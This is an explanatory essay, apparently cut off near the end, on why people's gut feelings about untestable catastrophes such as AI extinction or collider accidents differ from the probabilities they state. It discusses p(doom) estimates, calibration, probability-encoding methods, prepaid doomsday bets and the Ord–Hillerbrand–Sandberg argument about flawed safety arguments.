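# Gut feeling and stated probability in judging catastrophic risks that cannot be tested

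## Felt risk, stated probability and events that cannot be tested

Some catastrophes that people try to guard against have never happened, such as a machine wiping out humanity or a physics experiment destroying the Earth. People judging such a risk have no past cases to count, and they often end up with both a probability they would state if asked and a feeling about the danger that may not match it. Psychologists, philosophers and forecasters disagree about whether people should act on the stated probability or the feeling.

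A researcher might say that there is a 10% chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will kill everyone, yet still pay into a pension every month. Her estimate is not unusual in the field. During the public argument over such estimates in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Judging by her habits, though, the researcher feels little fear. A nervous flyer has the opposite problem. He knows that only about one flight in several million ends in a fatal crash, but he grips the armrest anyway.

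*Felt risk*, or "gut feeling", is how likely and how alarming an outcome seems to a person before any calculation. *Stated probability* is the number the person gives when asked how likely the outcome is. The flyer's felt risk is high relative to the stated probability, and the researcher's is low. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described the researcher's condition in himself as a convinced head and an unconvinced gut.

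Felt risk and stated probability are not always independent. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of AI, puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Yet he said in a CNN interview, cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), that people who offer such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling". If he is right, many stated probabilities are felt risks converted into percentages, and a mismatch between the two may mean only that the conversion was done badly.

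### Retirement saving as evidence of a gap

Onlookers often treat a person's ordinary behaviour as proof that the person doesn't believe the probability of catastrophe they state. The blogger Sean Goedecke describes readers who thought that anyone who really believed such estimates would be bombing data centres instead of posting on Twitter. A milder complaint is that anyone who believed them would not save for a pension.

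Having a pension is weaker evidence of how much risk a person feels than it seems, because retirement savings are useful only to people who survive. A 10% chance of extinction leaves a 90% chance of growing old, or at least of not dying this way. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives the 90% figure directly under its headline. If the 10% risk is spread evenly over thirty years of saving, an investment that grows at 5% a year has an expected growth of about 4.6% a year, and few people would close an account over that difference.

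People who state higher odds of catastrophe should change their behaviour more, but the saving habits of some AI safety workers don't follow that pattern. Business Insider asked six of them about their odds and their finances, and Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* summarises the answers. Adam Gleave, who runs a research nonprofit, gives 15% for catastrophe or extinction over the next several decades. He is saving more than before because he expects advanced AI to make jobs scarce. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, gives 99.9% for extinction over the next century unless humanity changes course. He still saves because he thinks even a small chance of survival makes money worth having. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives more than 50% within ten years and has not added to his 401(k), an American workplace retirement account,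 for about a decade (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*).

Soares and Yampolskiy draw opposite conclusions about saving, though they may see much the same risk over the next ten years. Their figures cover different periods. If the yearly risk stays constant, 99.9% over a century comes to almost exactly 50% per decade, since halving the chance of survival ten times leaves about one in a thousand. Neither man has said that the yearly risk is constant, so the comparison is rough. It still shows that an onlooker cannot infer a person's real belief from their savings, even though Soares looks consistent and Yampolskiy looks as if he does not believe his own estimate.

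An observer also can't reliably tell how strongly people feel a risk from how they live. One contributor to the forum thread *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* sought counselling after coming to expect advanced AI about twenty years sooner, and compared the experience to a terminal diagnosis. Despite feeling the risk so strongly, the contributor is "still saving for retirement", but has moved into AI work and now donates only to reducing existential risk. If the essay *You can't really bet on doom* is right, career and donations are the choices to watch. It argues that someone who sees some hope in stopping AI should put a lot of time and money into the effort, and that many of the prominent pessimists do. As for other choices, Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* that a normal life is worth living even for someone who thinks disaster is likely and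 near. He gives a roughly 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime and still plans for retirement, partly for peace of mind.

Comparing risks with the same stated probability is more telling. Axios points out that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. If the researcher would be terrified on a plane with a 10% chance of crashing but is calm about a 10% chance of extinction, then the same stated probability goes with two very different felt risks. The comparison has to be of her alarm rather than her choices, because she can refuse to board the plane for the price of a ticket but has no similar way to opt out of the future of AI.

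### Calibration and coherence

There are two standard tests of stated probabilities. One is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of 200 days, it should rain on about 20 of them. Calibration can only be judged over a set of forecasts, because a single forecast of 10% is compatible with rain or no rain.

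*Coherence* means that a person's probabilities agree with one another under the rules of probability, and it can be checked without any outcomes. The usual argument against incoherence uses a set of bets. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to a war breaking out within the next three years. Asked separately about its breaking out in the first, second and third years, she gives 5% to each. The three years cover every case without overlap, so her yearly figures should add up to 10%, but they add up to 15%.

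Suppose each probability is the price at which she would buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. She sells a bookmaker a ticket on war within three years for $10 and in return buys the three single-year tickets for $5 each, which leaves her $5 down. If there is no war, no ticket pays and she loses the $5. If war breaks out in the second year, she owes $100 on the ticket she sold and collects $100 on her second-year ticket, so she still loses $5. The same is true if war breaks out in the first or third year.

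Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend such checks for extreme events with probabilities near zero, where accuracy is hard to establish and even careful judges are erratic. Citing research by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, they add that people give tiny probabilities too much weight when a question draws attention to them and may otherwise ignore them. That would fit the flyer, whose attention is on the wing. It may also fit the researcher, although 10% is not a tiny probability.

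Coherence is still a weak test. Someone who gives extinction a probability of 1% and survival 99% passes it, and so does someone who gives extinction 90% and survival 10%, although they cannot both be well informed.

### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast

A calibration test would settle the matter, but none is possible for extinction. The flyer can know the crash rate because airlines fly every day and investigators count the wrecks. There is no such record for AI. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that humanity had never created beings that might soon be smarter than itself, and that nobody knew how to give a sensible estimate. He still called it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, and thought 10% was not unreasonable, NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports.

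Nobody can make up for the missing record by running trials, because there is only one Earth and the century cannot be repeated. People who forecast extinction also get no useful feedback. A weather forecaster learns by the next evening whether it rained and adjusts, but someone who forecasts extinction by 2100 will probably die of another cause before then, without learning how accurate she was. If extinction does happen, nobody will be alive to score the forecast.

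This last point biases any ranking of forecasters by score. Karger and colleagues give two common scoring rules. If *f* is the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, the Brier score is 2 × (1 − *f*)², which runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). The logarithmic score is ln(*f*), which runs from 0 (best) to minus infinity. The scores for forecasts of 1% and 10% are as follows.

| Forecast of extinction | If humanity survives | If humanity dies out |
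|---|---|---|
| 1% | Brier 0.0002, log −0.01 | Brier 1.96, log −4.61 |
| 10% | Brier 0.02, log −0.11 | Brier 1.62, log −2.30 |

Only the scores in the middle column can ever matter to anyone, and there the lower forecast always gets the better score, even if 10% was exactly right. Under the logarithmic rule, a person who feels sure that extinction will not happen and states a probability of 0% would score minus infinity if it did happen, but she would not be alive to see the score.

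A safe decade, shown in the middle column, favours the lower forecast only slightly. Suppose an observer starts out thinking 1% and 10% equally credible as estimates of the risk for the coming decade, and the decade passes safely. Survival had a probability of 99% on one view and 90% on the other, so it shifts the odds towards the 1% estimate by a factor of 99/90, or 1.1. The observer's confidence in that estimate rises from 50% to about 52%. If the decade could be repeated with the same risk each time, it would take 32 safe decades in a row to bring the odds to 20 to 1. A single extinction would shift the odds by a factor of ten towards the 10% estimate, but nobody would survive to use that evidence.

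Evidence other than the outcome itself can still separate the two forecasts. Karger and colleagues propose clusters of early-warning indicators that resolve within a few years, though they admit that the link between any such indicator and extinction is debatable. They also propose *reciprocal scoring*, in which two teams of forecasters with good records each try to predict the other team's median answer. The teams get feedback within days, but it only measures how well they predict other good forecasters, and both teams could do that perfectly while being wrong about AI.

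### What people mean by p(doom)

Most of the numbers above are called *p(doom)*, a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. This definition is loose because people use the term differently. Some mean literal extinction, as Axios notes, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists further readings. The term may cover the next five to ten years or the next two centuries, and it may be conditional on someone building artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people across most tasks) or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them).

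These choices can matter more than any disagreement about AI. Suppose two people with identical beliefs think there is an 80% chance that someone builds superintelligence this century, and a 30% chance that it happens within ten years. If it happens, they see a 25% chance that humans immediately and permanently lose control, and in that case a 40% chance that everyone promptly dies. Each person's p(doom) depends on which question they think they are answering.

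| What "doom" means | Calculation | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone within ten years | 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.40 | 3% |
| AI kills everyone this century | 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.40 | 8% |
| Humans permanently lose control this century | 0.80 × 0.25 | 20% |
| Humans permanently lose control, if someone builds superintelligence | 0.25 | 25% |

Two people can give probabilities of 3% and 25% without disagreeing. A commenter on King's essay gives a more extreme example. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, by which she means the chance that humans lose power to AI. Bob says his is 5%, but he means the chance that AI kills everyone. He thinks a loss of power is 95% likely and accepts it for the sake of progress. Alice concludes that Bob thinks a loss of power is unlikely. Neither notices how closely their forecasts agree, or how much they disagree about whether that future is acceptable.

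The probability of a catastrophe also depends on what people do about the danger, and speakers often leave this condition out. Yampolskiy's 99.9% holds only if humanity does not change course. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the 2000s, wants every such probability tied to a course of action, and would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction, according to *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*.

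### Separating a real gap from an apparent one

The same looseness can make one person's gut feeling and stated probability appear to conflict. Suppose the researcher holds the beliefs in the table. Asked for her p(doom), she says 20%, meaning the chance of a loss of control at some point this century. But when she fills in her pension form, her gut feeling is responding to the chance that she and her children will be dead within ten years, which her own beliefs put at 3%. Her calm may be proportionate to that risk. She can be called inconsistent only if the feeling and the number are about the same outcome, by the same date, under the same conditions.

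The flyer's case needs a different check, because felt risk mixes how likely an outcome seems with how alarming it is. If he had the same one-in-several-million chance of losing his suitcase, he would not think about it. The odds are the same, so his fear of flying comes from how bad a crash would be. He may have no false belief about how likely a crash is. If offered a bet on whether the plane will land safely, he would probably bet as everyone else does. If so, telling him the crash rate would not address his fear, because he already accepts that rate.

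Severity cannot explain the researcher's calm in the same way. Extinction is worse than a plane crash, so if her feeling followed severity, she would be more frightened than her number suggests. If checking the definitions does not account for her calm, two explanations remain, and they are hard to tell apart from outside. She may believe the 10% but be unable to feel anything about an event so large and unfamiliar, in which case her calm is no evidence that the risk is low. Or she may partly reject the argument behind the 10%, for reasons she has not put into words, and believe the probability is lower than she states.

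## How a gut feeling is turned into a number

If the researcher privately believes the risk is below 10%, asking her again for a percentage will probably get the same 10%. *Backward mapping* instead means starting from a felt risk and searching for the number that would produce the same feeling or choice.

In the 1970s, decision analysts, who advise companies and governments on choices under uncertainty, developed a procedure for turning a gut feeling into a probability. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein (1975) describe how their group at the Stanford Research Institute did this in *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis*. Their best-known tool is the *probability wheel*, a disk with a fixed pointer and two sectors, one orange and one blue, whose relative sizes the interviewer can change.

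The interviewer offers two bets with the same prize. One pays if the uncertain event happens, and the other pays if the wheel stops on orange. The wheel is a *reference lottery*, a gamble with a known chance that the person compares with the event. If the person picks the event, they must think it more likely than orange, so the interviewer enlarges the orange area. If they pick the wheel, they must think the event less likely, so the interviewer shrinks the orange area. When the person has no preference between the bets, the orange share of the disk is their probability for the event.

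This is slower than asking for a percentage, but Staël von Holstein and Matheson (1978), in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, report that most people find it hard to state probabilities directly, and that many who prefer to do so have little confidence in their first figures.

Giving both bets the same prize keeps the person's attitude to money out of the answer. Let *p* be her probability for the event, *q* the orange share of the wheel, *W* how well off she feels with the prize and *L* how well off she feels without it. The event bet is worth *pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* to her, and the wheel bet is worth *qW* + (1 − *q*)*L*. The difference is (*p* − *q*)(*W* − *L*), so she prefers the event bet whenever *p* is larger than *q*, whether the prize is $10 or $10,000. If she were asked instead how much she would stake on the event, her attitude to money would affect the answer. As the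 AI researcher Andrew Critch points out in *Credence*, people with different incomes and different needs for security would stake different amounts even on the same roulette wheel.

The risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue writes in *Improve Your Estimations with the Equivalent Bet Test* that Douglas Hubbard reintroduced the wheel as the *equivalent bet test* in his book *How to Measure Anything* (2007). In Hubbard's version, the wheel stays at 90% and the person adjusts their estimate instead. Martin-Vegue once asked a friend for a range that he was 90% sure contained the length of a Chevrolet Suburban, and promised to buy him lunch if it did. The friend said 1 foot to 50 feet. Anyone would rather bet on that range than on a wheel that wins 90% of the time, which shows that the range is far too wide. Critch and the writer Julia Galef teach people to run the test in their heads, keeping the event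 fixed and adjusting the chance of winning the lottery.

### A worked example

A homeowner wants to know how likely her builders are to finish the kitchen by Christmas, but says she has no idea. She first has to define "finish", and decides it means that the oven works and the builders are gone. Staël von Holstein and Matheson's test of a definition is whether a clairvoyant could settle the question without asking for clarification, and many uses of p(doom) would fail it. She is then asked to choose between a bet that the kitchen will be finished and a bet with a known chance of winning, each paying $1,000 on Christmas Day. Her choice shows whether she thinks the kitchen is more or less likely than that known chance, and each question halves the range of probabilities that remains.

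| Orange share of the wheel | Her choice | Where her probability can lie |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Wheel | 0% to 50% |
| 25% | Kitchen | 25% to 50% |
| 37.5% | Wheel | 25% to 37.5% |
| 31% | Cannot choose | Somewhere near 31% |

Three choices have cut the range from 100 percentage points to 12.5, and seven in all would bring it below one point if she could keep choosing. But at 31% she says the interviewer might as well flip a coin, so he looks for where her indifference begins and ends. She still picks the kitchen at 28%, cannot choose at 34% and picks the wheel at 36%. Her answer is a range that lies between 28% and 36%. Critch advises people to report a range like this because it shows others where the person answering changes their mind.

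She can check the result by reversing the bet, so that she wins the prize if the kitchen is *not* finished. If her beliefs are the same, she should find it impossible to choose at some point between 64% and 72%. If she gets stuck at 50% instead, something other than her belief, perhaps a reluctance to bet against her own kitchen, has affected at least one of the searches.

Answers can change considerably within one conversation. Staël von Holstein and Matheson print a sample interview, closely modelled on a real one, in which a marketing man judges the sales of a new machine. He is at first indifferent between a bet on sales above 1,000 units and a bet on the wheel when the wheel is 45% orange, but later in the session he is indifferent at 65%. He also gives a 10% chance to sales above 3,000 units, and later only 5% to sales above 2,500. Those two answers are incoherent, because any sales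 figure above 3,000 is also above 2,500. If his case is typical, the range at the end of a single search understates how much the number can vary.

An interviewer can also keep the probability on the wheel fixed and vary the event, for instance by asking for the date by which the kitchen is 90% likely to be ready. In the experiment reported in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, people did slightly but consistently better when the event was fixed and the probability varied, and most of them preferred that method.

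### Methods without a wheel

A quicker method is to imagine that the answer is about to be revealed. Someone who says her grant application will probably succeed may notice, as she imagines opening the letter, that she is braced for a rejection. The exercise can expose a belief a person has been avoiding, but it is much worse at measuring small risks. A nervous flyer who imagines that the pilot is about to announce whether the plane will land safely will feel dread at the thought of a crash, however unlikely he thinks it is.

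In the *statement-counting test*, a person estimates how many statements she could make, all with the same confidence, before one of them was wrong. If she would expect one error in a hundred, her confidence is 99%. For a risk of one in a million, she would have to imagine making a million statements. This would take almost a year at one every ten seconds, eight hours a day, and she would find it hard not to imagine herself getting tired and careless. Each statement would also have to be as likely to be true as the original, and she cannot choose such statements without already having some idea of how likely that is. Yudkowsky had this problem with the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. He wanted to put the chance that it would destroy the world below one in a million, but doubted that he could make a million comparable statements and be wrong only once.

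Another approach is to ask how much evidence a person would need before giving a claim a 50% probability. Suppose a stranger claims that he can make any coin land heads by willpower. Heads is certain if he is right and has a chance of one half if he is wrong, so each head doubles the odds in his favour. Someone who would be evenly torn after ten heads in a row must have started at odds of about 1 to 1,000, and someone who would need twenty must have started at about 1 to 1,000,000. In practice, most people would suspect a trick coin long before the twentieth toss. The method is also hard to apply to extinction, because people rarely agree on how strong a piece of evidence about AI is.

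For small risks, Staël von Holstein and Matheson suggest using a list of reference events with known chances, ordered from most to least likely. The person goes down the list until an event seems as likely as the one in question. Dice rolls, coin tosses and five-card poker deals provide enough events for the list.

| Reference event | Chance |
|---|---|
| Two sixes from two dice | 1 in 36 |
| Ten heads in a row | 1 in 1,024 |
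| Four of a kind | 1 in 4,165 |
| Fifteen heads in a row | 1 in 32,768 |
| Royal flush | 1 in 649,740 |
| Twenty heads in a row | 1 in 1,048,576 |

The 1978 manual gives the chance of a royal flush as roughly 1 in 65,000, apparently a slip for 1 in 650,000. Few readers would notice, because neither figure evokes a particular feeling. For people who don't play cards, the manual proposes a sheet of graph paper with a million squares, from which a random device will pick one. It also advises writing small chances as fractions, since people can tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000 more easily than 0.01 from 0.001. However, the choice of format can change the answers, in one survey by a factor of about a million.

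Staël von Holstein and Matheson prefer to split a rare event into steps that are each fairly likely, and use the wheel on those steps instead of judging the event directly. If an event requires three steps, each with a 10% chance given the ones before, its chance is one in a thousand, but nobody has to judge a chance smaller than one in ten. This method, called *decomposition*, works only if the person has found the right steps.

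### Calibration training

Someone can run the search perfectly and still get a bad number, because the method only measures how confident she feels. Don Wood of the oil company Atlantic Richfield gave people true-or-false questions and asked how likely each of their answers was to be right. When they said 90%, they were right about 65% of the time. Two petroleum engineers disagreed about whether John Wayne had ever won an Academy Award, and each was 100% sure. Wayne had won one, for *True Grit*. E. C. Capen reported Wood's results in a 1976 article, which is reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984).

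In calibration training, people give probabilities for many questions and then see their score. *The Simulation Calibration Formulation* (2015) describes the intended effect. A person learns that when she has the feeling she used to call 80% certainty, she is right 60% of the time, and she begins to call it 60%. The essay also proposes practising with imagined wheels before keeping score, on the untested hunch that people would learn faster without the embarrassment of being wrong.

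The strongest evidence in Capen's article that feedback improves probability estimates comes from weather forecasters. He cites a study by Winkler and Murphy of meteorologists whose probabilities showed little or no bias, which he attributes to years of almost immediate feedback. A short course of feedback may achieve much less. Forecasters also have good data and know their subject, so feedback may be only part of the reason for their results.

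Some of the gain is possible without training. Capen had people estimate a number of beans, which was 951, and give a range around their guess. He then calculated how well they would have done if each had assumed that their range had only a 40% chance of containing the true number and had widened it to a 90% range by a standard formula. The widened ranges would have contained the true number in 76% of cases, which is still short of 90% but which Capen counts as a significant improvement.

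Even checking whether training has worked requires many questions whose answers are known. In Capen's example, a person makes 20 statements that she calls 70% likely and gets 10 right instead of the expected 14. A well-calibrated person would do that badly about 5% of the time, so the result is not conclusive. For rare events, the number of forecasts needed becomes impractical. Suppose she says "one in a thousand" about things that really happen one time in a hundred. About 300 of her forecasts would have to be settled before she had a 95% chance of seeing even one of the events and beginning to suspect her mistake.

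### Where the wheel fails for extinction

The equivalent bet test assumes that the prize is worth the same to the person whether or not the event happens. A finished kitchen barely affects what someone can do with $1,000, but extinction makes the money worthless. If the researcher can bet on extinction by 2050 or on a wheel, with both prizes due in 2050, she should take the wheel even if only a sliver of it is orange. Betting on survival doesn't help, because whenever she is alive to be paid, the survival bet always pays and the wheel pays only sometimes. She should therefore refuse the wheel until it is entirely orange. She would make the same choices whether she thought survival was 99% or 1% likely.

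She could imagine instead that an oracle already knows the answer and will pay her today. This makes the prize collectable, but she still has to spend it in a world that may be about to end. Let *a* be the value of the prize to her if extinction is coming and *b* its value if it is not. The bet on extinction is worth *pa*. The wheel is worth *q*(*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*), because she may win on the wheel in either kind of world. She is indifferent when

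*q* = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If *a* equals *b*, the wheel shows her true probability. If the prize would be worth half as much to her in a doomed world, a belief of 10% gives a reading of about 5%. If she would feel ghoulish about profiting from everyone's death, the reading falls further. She might then conclude that her gut feeling is lower than 10%, even though the reading is low only because she dislikes the bet.

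Another way to make the stakes equal is to make the lottery as terrible as the event, as Yudkowsky did when he compared a collider with a doomsday lottery. The researcher would then choose between living with AI and spinning a wheel on which orange kills everyone. This removes the problem of worthless money, but she would feel responsible for the result of the spin in a way that she does not for the progress of AI. She might therefore refuse a wheel with a 1% chance of disaster while believing that AI carries a 10% chance. High stakes can also distort the feeling itself. Staël von Holstein and Matheson warn that people may overestimate the probability of an event such as a nuclear reactor accident because its disastrous consequences make it come easily to mind.

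People may also feel no difference between a risk of one in ten thousand and a risk of one in a million. On a wheel a metre across, an orange sector representing one in ten thousand would be about 0.3 millimetres wide at the rim, and a sector representing one in a million would be too thin to see. Staël von Holstein and Matheson recommend the wheel only for probabilities between 10% and 90%. The difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention. For a world of eight billion people, one in ten thousand means 800,000 expected deaths and one in a million means 8,000. This objection is serious for the tiny risks that physicists discuss, but it is weaker against the researcher's 10%, which is just within the wheel's range.

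No one can show that calibration learned on quiz questions carries over to estimates of extinction risk. Martin-Vegue says that such skills carry over to forecasts of cyberattacks, which may take years or decades to settle, but he gives no data. They may not carry over to extinction, because a researcher's feeling about it has different sources. A quiz player learns how often she is right when she half-remembers a fact. The researcher's feeling comes from arguments she has read, from her colleagues and perhaps from her mood, and she has never seen how often feelings of that kind turn out to be right.

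### Prepaid bets on the end of the world

In a *prepaid bet*, the optimist pays the pessimist first, because the pessimist could not collect after the world ended. The pessimist pays back a larger sum if the world survives, and otherwise has had the use of the money. The best-known example is a bet between Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan, which Caplan announced in January 2017 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030.

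Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the full terms. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth. He also wins if someone in control of an AI deliberately uses it to end the world.

The odds look like even money, which suggests that a pessimist should accept only if she thinks doom at least 50% likely. This ignores interest. Suppose she takes $100 now and repays *R* dollars after *n* years if the world survives. If her probability of doom is *p*, she expects to repay (1 − *p*)*R*. At a yearly interest rate of *r*, $100 today is equivalent to 100(1 + *r*)ⁿ at the end. She breaks even when the two are equal, which gives

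*p* = 1 − 100(1 + *r*)ⁿ / *R*.

If the repayment is $200 after ten years and interest is 5%, the break-even probability of doom is about 19%. The borrower expects to gain on average if she thinks doom is more likely than that.

Yudkowsky's repayment rises with inflation, so *r* must be the real interest rate, the rate above inflation. Caplan notes that $100 would double in the time available at a real rate of 5.5%, and he regards the bet as mainly a wager that real rates will stay below that. In 2026 he made a second bet on similar terms, described in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026). He paid Greg Colbourn $250 in return for $500, again adjusted for inflation and due on 1 January 2030. The shorter wait greatly changes what the bet implies.

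| Real interest rate | Break-even probability, Yudkowsky (13 years) | Break-even probability, Colbourn (4 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |

Each figure is the probability at which that man would break even if he cared only about the money. Yudkowsky clearly had other motives, since he wanted Caplan's announcement to mention that he was trying to exploit Caplan's perfect betting record to save the world. A hundred dollars is also a small enough sum that someone might bet it as a joke.

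Refusing a prepaid bet reveals even less, because an ordinary loan wouldn't have to be repaid after the end of the world either. If the researcher can borrow $100 at 5%, she will owe $163 after ten years instead of the $200 she would owe under the bet, so she has no reason to take the bet however likely she thinks extinction is. Caplan argues that pessimists who took their view seriously would be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. That might follow for someone who is nearly certain of doom, but if the researcher puts the risk at 10%, she should expect that she will probably still have to repay the debt.

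Someone could still try to find her probability by varying the repayment, as the interviewer varies the size of the orange section on the wheel. Over ten years at 5% interest, a person who puts the chance of extinction at 10% should accept a repayment of up to $181, and a person who puts it at 1% should accept up to $165. But if the right interest rate for her is 6%, a limit of $181 means that she puts the chance at 1%, not 10%. The highest repayment she should accept differs by less than two cents between a probability of one in ten thousand and one in a million.

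## The case for trusting the feeling over an invented number

Neither the wheel nor the prepaid bet gives the researcher a number she can rely on, so perhaps she should stop looking for one. Yudkowsky makes the best-known case for this in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008), which he expected to surprise readers who knew him as an advocate of reasoning by the laws of probability. He advises people who have only a gut feeling of uncertainty to usually use it as it is, because any percentage they invent will probably serve them worse.

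Yudkowsky thinks the laws of probability still apply to feelings. A baseball fan who makes inconsistent bets on where a high ball will land can lose money wherever it comes down. But consistent probabilities are often too hard for people to work out.

A fielder catches a ball without working out the probability that it will land on each patch of grass. He watches it, runs and adjusts, and his brain handles the uncertainty without putting it into words. If he stopped to assign probabilities, his numbers might well be worse than his feeling, and he would miss the catch. Yudkowsky thinks catching the ball matters more than having consistent probabilities about it.

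Yudkowsky's rule is that "Numbers should come from numbers." An airline crash rate meets this rule, but a percentage based on a gut feeling does not, because calling a feeling "one in a thousand" does not make it right 999 times in a thousand. He still thinks people should use good figures when they have them, since almost any numerical basis is better than a vague feeling. He also grants that putting numbers on feelings can expose mistakes such as the *conjunction fallacy*, which is judging a detailed story more likely than one of its parts.

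Yudkowsky has since made the same complaint about AI. In the thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he says that forcing intuitions into probabilities "may do violence to your own mind", and that most people asked for a p(doom) lack the calibration training to give a meaningful one. The AI researcher Neel Nanda declined to give an interviewer his p(doom) because he had little confidence in his answer and thought asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are. One commenter objects that numbers are clear and can be checked against one another, and has not seen Yudkowsky argue at length that the harm outweighs these benefits.

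Comparing a gut feeling about extinction to a fielder's feeling for a ball makes the gut feeling look more reliable than it is. The fielder has practised on thousands of balls and knows at once when he has missed, but nobody has practised on extinctions. Yudkowsky can show that the fielder's feeling is better than a number the fielder might state, but for extinction he can show only that an invented number is no better than the feeling it came from.

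### The collider argument

Yudkowsky was responding to a talk at the Global Catastrophic Risks conference in Oxford in 2008, shortly before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider. Several lines of argument suggested that the collider could not destroy the Earth. The speaker thought there was at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the theory, model or calculations behind these arguments were wrong and, if they were, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the collider would destroy the world. Multiplying these gives a chance of at least 1 in a million, or at least 6,500 expected deaths among the 6.5 billion people then alive.

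Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the formula behind this argument. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report can give only *P*(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The probability that matters is

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

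Suppose a report estimates the risk at one in a billion. With the speaker's two figures, the chance that the report is right contributes about one in a billion to the total risk, and the chance that it is wrong contributes one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and it would hardly change if the report had called the catastrophe impossible.

At the same conference, Michelangelo Mangano, co-author of the main study of black holes at the collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). That is less than the chance of being dealt six royal flushes in a row. Even if the figure came from a flawless calculation, nobody can be that sure of the assumptions behind it. So a probability can be calculated from other numbers, as Yudkowsky asks, and still be far too low as an estimate of the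 overall risk.

Ord and colleagues' best evidence is how often experts make mistakes. They cite an estimate that between 1 and 10 per 1,000 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of cases, although lives depend on their arithmetic. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model.

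Their closest example is an earlier collider at Brookhaven, in New York State. One worry was that it might create *strange matter*, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. A key study for the safety report put the risk at less than two in a billion per year, using an argument of around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is over a million times the estimated risk.

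The safety case did have a gap. It relied on the Earth having survived similar collisions, which cosmic rays cause all the time. But even if such collisions often destroyed planets, everyone alive would be living on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after the collider started running. After correcting for it, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original bound. The episode supports a substantial *P*(not *A*), but it gives no reason to think that a flawed safety argument means the world is in danger.

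Nobody has an error rate from which to estimate *P*(*X* | not *A*), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is wrong. Scott Alexander's *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010) suggests going back to what one would have believed without the argument. Suppose someone thinks Bob has almost no chance of winning a lottery, then learns that she may have misunderstood how the lottery works. It might be rigged, but she has no reason to think this favours Bob, so her estimate of his chance stays the same. For a physics experiment, the belief to go back to might be a chance of disaster well below 1 in 1,000.

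Ord and colleagues take a more cautious approach to the collider than the speaker did. They ask how small *P*(*X* | not *A*), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths, the overall chance of disaster, *P*(*X*), must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, *P*(*X* | not *A*) must then be below 0.15%, and they think it would be overly bold to assume this without arguing for it. A physicist might find it obvious that the chance is that low, but the two sides would then know exactly what they disagreed about, without either having to invent a probability of disaster.

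### Whether another paper could help

Yudkowsky accepts that the safety papers might be wrong and that the collider might then be dangerous. He says he would not have objected to the reasoning if the speaker had put it in words rather than numbers. He objects to the air of authority that numbers give to a guess, and to the suggestion that more analysis could make the collider safe enough to switch on. He argues that once someone treats the chance of an undetected error as a reason for fear, "no possible physics paper" can remove that reason, because the next paper might contain an error too. He also suspects that the speaker's side would have produced the same figures whatever physicists had published, and he gives this a probability of 75%.

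Ord and colleagues have a partial answer. If two safety arguments are independent, the risk becomes unknown again only if both fail. The chance that both fail is 1 in a million if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing.

The study by Mangano and Steven Giddings has three such layers. First, several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. Second, any that did not evaporate should keep their electric charge, in which case we would already know from those made by cosmic rays whether they were dangerous. Third, if both arguments fail, the black holes would either grow too slowly to matter within the Earth's lifetime or would already have destroyed old stars that astronomers can still see.

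But arguments that rely on some of the same physics can fail together. Suppose each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing by itself, and there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance of a shared mistake that defeats them all.

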